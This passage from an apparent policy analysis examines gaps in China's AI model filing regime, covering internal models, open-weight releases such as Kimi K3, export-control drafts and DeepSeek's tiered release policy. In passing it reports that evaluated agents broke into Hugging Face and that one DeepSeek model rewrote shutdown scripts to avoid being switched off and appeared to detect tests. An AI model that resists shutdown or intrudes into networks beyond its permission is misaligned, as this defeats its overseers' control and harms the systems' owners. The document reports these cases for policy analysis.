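| Filed, then updated or given new tools | New self-assessment, and a change filing for major changes | Very few recorded changes | Abilities that no official has tested |
| Weights released for download | Anyone who runs them as a public service in China must file | Most large developers also need a filing for their own chatbot | Copies without safeguards |

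### Models inside companies

A developer can use its own model internally without a filing, however capable the model is. But some of the risk of losing control of a model arises during internal use, when developers give new models tools and test what they can do. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in an evaluation. A Chinese company wouldn't need a filing number to run a similar evaluation, so even a much better launch review could come too late to prevent such a break-in.

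Some Chinese rules and guidance apply during development. Breaking into someone else's network is illegal whether or not the model involved is public, and the ethics measures of March 2026 may require expert review of some highly autonomous systems. Version 3.0 of TC260's Framework also includes a section of non-binding safety guidelines for developing models. None of these lets the CAC block a training run by withholding a filing number.

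American companies have made such decisions themselves. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, reports that Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 to improve its safeguards. The filing rules would not require a Chinese developer to do the same.

Models sold only to businesses are a less clear case. If a customer builds one into a public app, the app needs a registration or a filing, so officials eventually learn of the model. If a power company uses it to manage equipment, the public may never have access, and the exemption probably applies. Such industrial use could be far more dangerous than a public app, and it may also become more common, since Chinese leaders have encouraged local governments to speed up the use of AI in critical infrastructure, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek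 Era* (2025). Sector regulators and the planned mandatory standard for agents are better suited than the filing to address these uses.

### Foreign users and later versions

A Chinese company that offers a model only to customers abroad doesn't need a filing either. The review's original purpose explains this exemption fairly well, because a chatbot that people in China can't use has little influence on Chinese public opinion. The exemption makes less sense for cyberattacks, since a foreign customer could use the model against a target anywhere, including China.

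The filing also can't protect China from foreign models that never enter its market, since an attacker abroad can use a model that has no Chinese filing number. In September 2026 the state security minister, Chen Yixin, warned that advanced American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could pose serious risks to China's critical information infrastructure, The Straits Times reports.

A product may change soon after its model has completed a filing. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) compared two successive versions of DeepSeek's V4 Pro, labelled 0424 and 0813, which look like dates less than four months apart. The newer version was substantially safer overall and much more likely to avoid persuading people on harmful topics. Although this update was an improvement, an official who had tested only the older version would have had an outdated picture of the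 newer one.

New tools can expand what a model can do as much as new training can. Yet under the lawyers' reading of the filing rules, a company can usually build a workflow around a filed model without changing the model's filing status. Officials may test the resulting app during registration, but they have no published test for what the added tools make possible.

### Kimi K3 after the release of its weights

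Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 (新华社, *中国企业发布全球最大规模的开源模型Kimi K3*, 2026). The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights, which are the numerical values it learned in training. Moonshot published the weights late on 27 July (李, *Kimi K3全栈开源，创下平台成立以来最快发布增长纪录*, 2026).

The public record doesn't show whether Moonshot filed K3 before or after these dates. Neither 新华社 nor 李 mentions a filing. Moonshot already offered other Kimi models, so it may have treated K3 as an update and carried out only a new self-assessment, or it may have completed a separate filing without announcing it. Kevin Xu says Chinese companies always notify officials or register before a release, so the CAC probably knew about K3, but Moonshot could have notified officials without K3 passing a test.

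If the CAC had refused K3 a filing number after 27 July, it could still have kept the model out of Moonshot's public chatbot in China. It could also have kept K3 out of other companies' Chinese apps, since each company would have needed its own filing to offer the model to the public. App stores and phone makers would also have had good reason to avoid K3.

But the CAC could not have recalled the downloaded copies. Moonshot announced that anyone could use K3 for internal research or build it into products, according to 北京日报's *月之暗面正式开源Kimi K3，人人都可下载部署* (2026). Internal research needs no filing even in China. The foreign hosting companies Nebius, Baseten and Fireworks supported K3 from the first day, 李 reports, and they don't need a Chinese filing number to serve customers elsewhere. Users can also retrain their copies to remove the safeguards.

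The model's size limits who can run it. In *Kimi and Xi*, a ChinaTalk podcast episode recorded shortly before the weights came out, staff writer Aqib Zakaria estimated that the equipment would consist of about a dozen specialised chips and cost a couple of million dollars. That would exclude most individual criminals but not a well-funded group. Renting access from a hosting company is much cheaper, but the host can watch for abuse and close the account.

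The filing number therefore gives officials the most leverage before a model's weights are public. If they ask a developer to delay releasing the weights, one that wants Chinese customers has a reason to agree, although no published rule expressly lets officials require a delay. After the release, they can punish the company, which may discourage another risky release but can't undo the first.

Moonshot made K3's weights available for download 11 days after launching the model. Lily Ottinger, another ChinaTalk writer, thought the wait might mean that Chinese developers were paying more attention to risk. Moonshot may also have waited because hosting companies and chip makers such as Huawei needed time to get their systems ready. British and American testers published critical findings on K3's safeguards during the wait, but Moonshot released the weights on the planned date.

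In October, Moonshot said it had removed cyber-related data from the training of a later model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, while keeping general coding skills, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). The model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the restrictions. It still did better than its predecessor, so the planned release would make more hacking ability available. Moonshot said it wanted to avoid releasing weights that raise the overall limit of cyber capability, which leaves it free to catch up with models that others have already released.

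### The October 2026 export-control draft

Export controls apply to some of the transfers that the filing misses. On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's list of banned and restricted exports, with public comments open until 15 November. The CAC was not one of the issuing ministries. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026), an account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV explained that the catalogue would cover large models that meet any of three thresholds:

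- training that used more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations, a measure of the total amount of calculation;
- more than 2 trillion parameters;
- capabilities that rank among the top ten in the world.

These thresholds are much closer to a definition of a frontier model than anything in the filing. In 2024 TC260 suggested registering AI systems above a computing threshold but gave no figure. The export draft gives one, though for a different purpose. K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would exceed the second threshold, but the rules exclude technology already made public through open-source release.

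Future open-weight releases would get automatic licences, which the account described as "immediate reporting and export". The government would learn about each release, but officials would have little opportunity to stop one. Foreign access through apps, websites and programming interfaces wouldn't count as a technology export, even if the service used a restricted model. Neither the filing nor the export controls would therefore cover a powerful model that a company hosts only for foreign customers.

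The draft is stricter about some specific dangers. AsiaOne reports that it would ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate or mutate malware, and restrict tools that use AI to find software flaws. A strong coding model can do both, so applying these entries to general models would conflict with the promise of automatic licences for open releases. Officials could instead apply them only to specialised hacking tools, which would exclude models like K3.

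On 22 October the CCTV-affiliated account said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration and obtained "open-source and overseas licensing rights". Neither company immediately replied when Reuters asked about it. Their services were already available abroad, as ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) notes, so the registration concerned the transfer of the technology itself. The ministries had published the draft only six days earlier, which left very little time to test a frontier model for dangerous abilities, so officials probably checked documents. The registration is good evidence that the state wants to know which models leave the country, but not that officials have found those models safe.

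### DeepSeek's three tiers

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of a policy on "systemic risks". The company describes the policy as an internal framework, according to 每日经济新闻's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026). The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Of these, only harmful manipulation has much in common with the content risks in the filing.

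DeepSeek now requires separate approvals for offering a model online and for releasing its weights, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). The company compares each unreleased model with the strongest open-weight model and with the leading closed models, and assigns a tier in each of four areas.

| Tier | Ability in a risk area | Conditions for releasing the weights |
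|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Analysis against red lines, measures to reduce the risk, and approval by the ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | Analysis showing a documented safety margin below the red lines, and approval by the ethics committee |

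In all tiers, DeepSeek will test the model without the filters used in its own online service. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, it can pause the release, choose another version or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026). This policy addresses open weights more directly than any rule in the filing.

The tiers' weakness is that they are relative. Each time a competitor releases a stronger open-weight model, DeepSeek's models can become more dangerous and still count as L1. If other developers adopted the same approach, each could justify a release by pointing to the previous one. The red lines are meant to set a fixed limit, but models are analyzed against them only from L2 up. A relative test makes some sense, since releasing a weaker model adds little risk if criminals can already download a stronger one. But this reasoning is less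 convincing for loss of control, because a new model may misbehave in ways that existing ones don't.

For example, Concordia AI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best open-weight models in every area tested, so the model would apparently qualify as L1. But it rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being switched off in 40% of the relevant cases without guardrails and 12% with them. The exact percentages are uncertain because the model often seemed to recognise this kind of test. DeepSeek plans to assess how its models tend to behave as well as what they can do, so the standard assessment could still catch such a fault, but the fault wouldn't automatically go to the committee.

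The policy's credibility depends on people inside the company. The ethics committee has at least seven members from teams such as management, safety, legal, product and operations, and can invite outside experts, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026). DeepSeek has promised to keep the teams that evaluate models separate from those that release them, and to state in each model's documentation which risks it assessed and why it published the model. But the company relies on expert judgement instead of numerical limits and hasn't committed to publishing its full analysis of safety margins. 刘 doubts that companies will always keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

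#### What prompted the policy

The Concordia AI test appeared a week before the policy, but it probably wasn't the policy's only cause. DeepSeek had commissioned the test, and a new committee and a release procedure would normally take longer than a week to prepare. In *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*, Chang and Hsiao relay a South China Morning Post report that DeepSeek had already completed a private evaluation of frontier risks. The report, which relied on unnamed sources, suggests that the company was already interested in the subject.

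The committee's full name includes "science and technology ethics", the term that Chinese ethics rules use, so DeepSeek may have created the committee because of those rules. The policy's four risk areas closely match the systemic risks in the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, so DeepSeek may also have had European customers and regulators in mind. There is no public evidence that the CAC ordered the policy or made a filing conditional on it.

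### How much informal contact covers

Officials could cover almost all the cases that Article 17 leaves out by contacting companies privately. They can ask a company about an internal model, a service offered abroad or weights it plans to release next month without first deciding whether the Interim Measures apply. Only a few Chinese companies can train the most capable models, and all of them depend on the state's goodwill. Irene Zhang argued on ChinaTalk that although the written procedure doesn't test for biological risks, the CAC is "probably in pretty close contact" with the developers. She thought officials would probably have some idea of what a model could do before its release.

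Her argument is convincing on whether officials know that a major model is coming, but weaker on whether they know how dangerous it is. Zakaria pointed out that a company would have to recognise that its new model was different and tell the government, and the government would have to believe it. A developer that hasn't tested its model properly can't tell the government how dangerous it is. Ottinger, who had visited several Chinese AI companies, had the impression that researchers make their models exactly as safe as the law requires, partly because they are short of computing power. If she is right, developers won't fill the gaps in the written rules voluntarily, though Moonshot and DeepSeek have since done more than she expected.

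K3 is the best available test of the informal system, and the result isn't encouraging. Informal contact didn't visibly delay the release, even though the developer was prominent, the launch was public and foreign testers had described the model's cyber abilities before the weights came out. Officials may have looked at the evidence and decided the risk was acceptable, or they may have had no good evidence of their own.

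Informal contact also works poorly with small developers. Once weights are public, anyone with enough equipment can modify them, and the CAC has no contacts at companies it doesn't know about. Independent monitors inside the leading companies would give officials more reliable information about internal models, but The Straits Times reports that China has not proposed them.

### Pressure for a lighter review

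The CAC would have to extend the review while other parts of the government want AI to spread quickly. The introduction to the governance principles in version 3.0 of the Framework calls for equal attention to development and security, but also makes innovation the "first priority". At the World AI Conference in July 2026, Xi Jinping spoke in favour of both open-source AI and human control. An official who wanted to hold back K3's weights would have had to delay a model that the state news agency was welcoming that week as a new step for China's AI development.

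Safety can also be a reason to release models openly. The Straits Times reports that Hugging Face used Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 to investigate the July break-in because more tightly restricted American models were less useful. A rule that kept every capable model from the public would also keep those models from people who fix software.

Companies have a more immediate reason to resist delay, because a model earns most of its money before a better one replaces it. Each extra week of testing is therefore expensive, especially for a start-up with little cash. The promise to streamline the filing in 2024 and the local payments for completing one show that officials already regard speed as part of the CAC's job.

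The number of applications adds to this pressure. Providers completed 133 filings in September and October 2026, more than three per working day, and the national office has to review each one after the province does. Reliably catching a service that succeeds at a network attack 10% of the time takes 29 attempts, so testing all of them this way would take 3,857 attempts in two months. Most of that testing would be wasted, since a shop's customer service bot, for example, is unlikely to take over a network.

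A lighter review for ordinary services would therefore not necessarily increase frontier risks. It could free staff and money for the few models that need long tests. But if the CAC shortened the procedure for everyone and still selected services by their influence on the public, it would save time without examining the most dangerous models any more closely.
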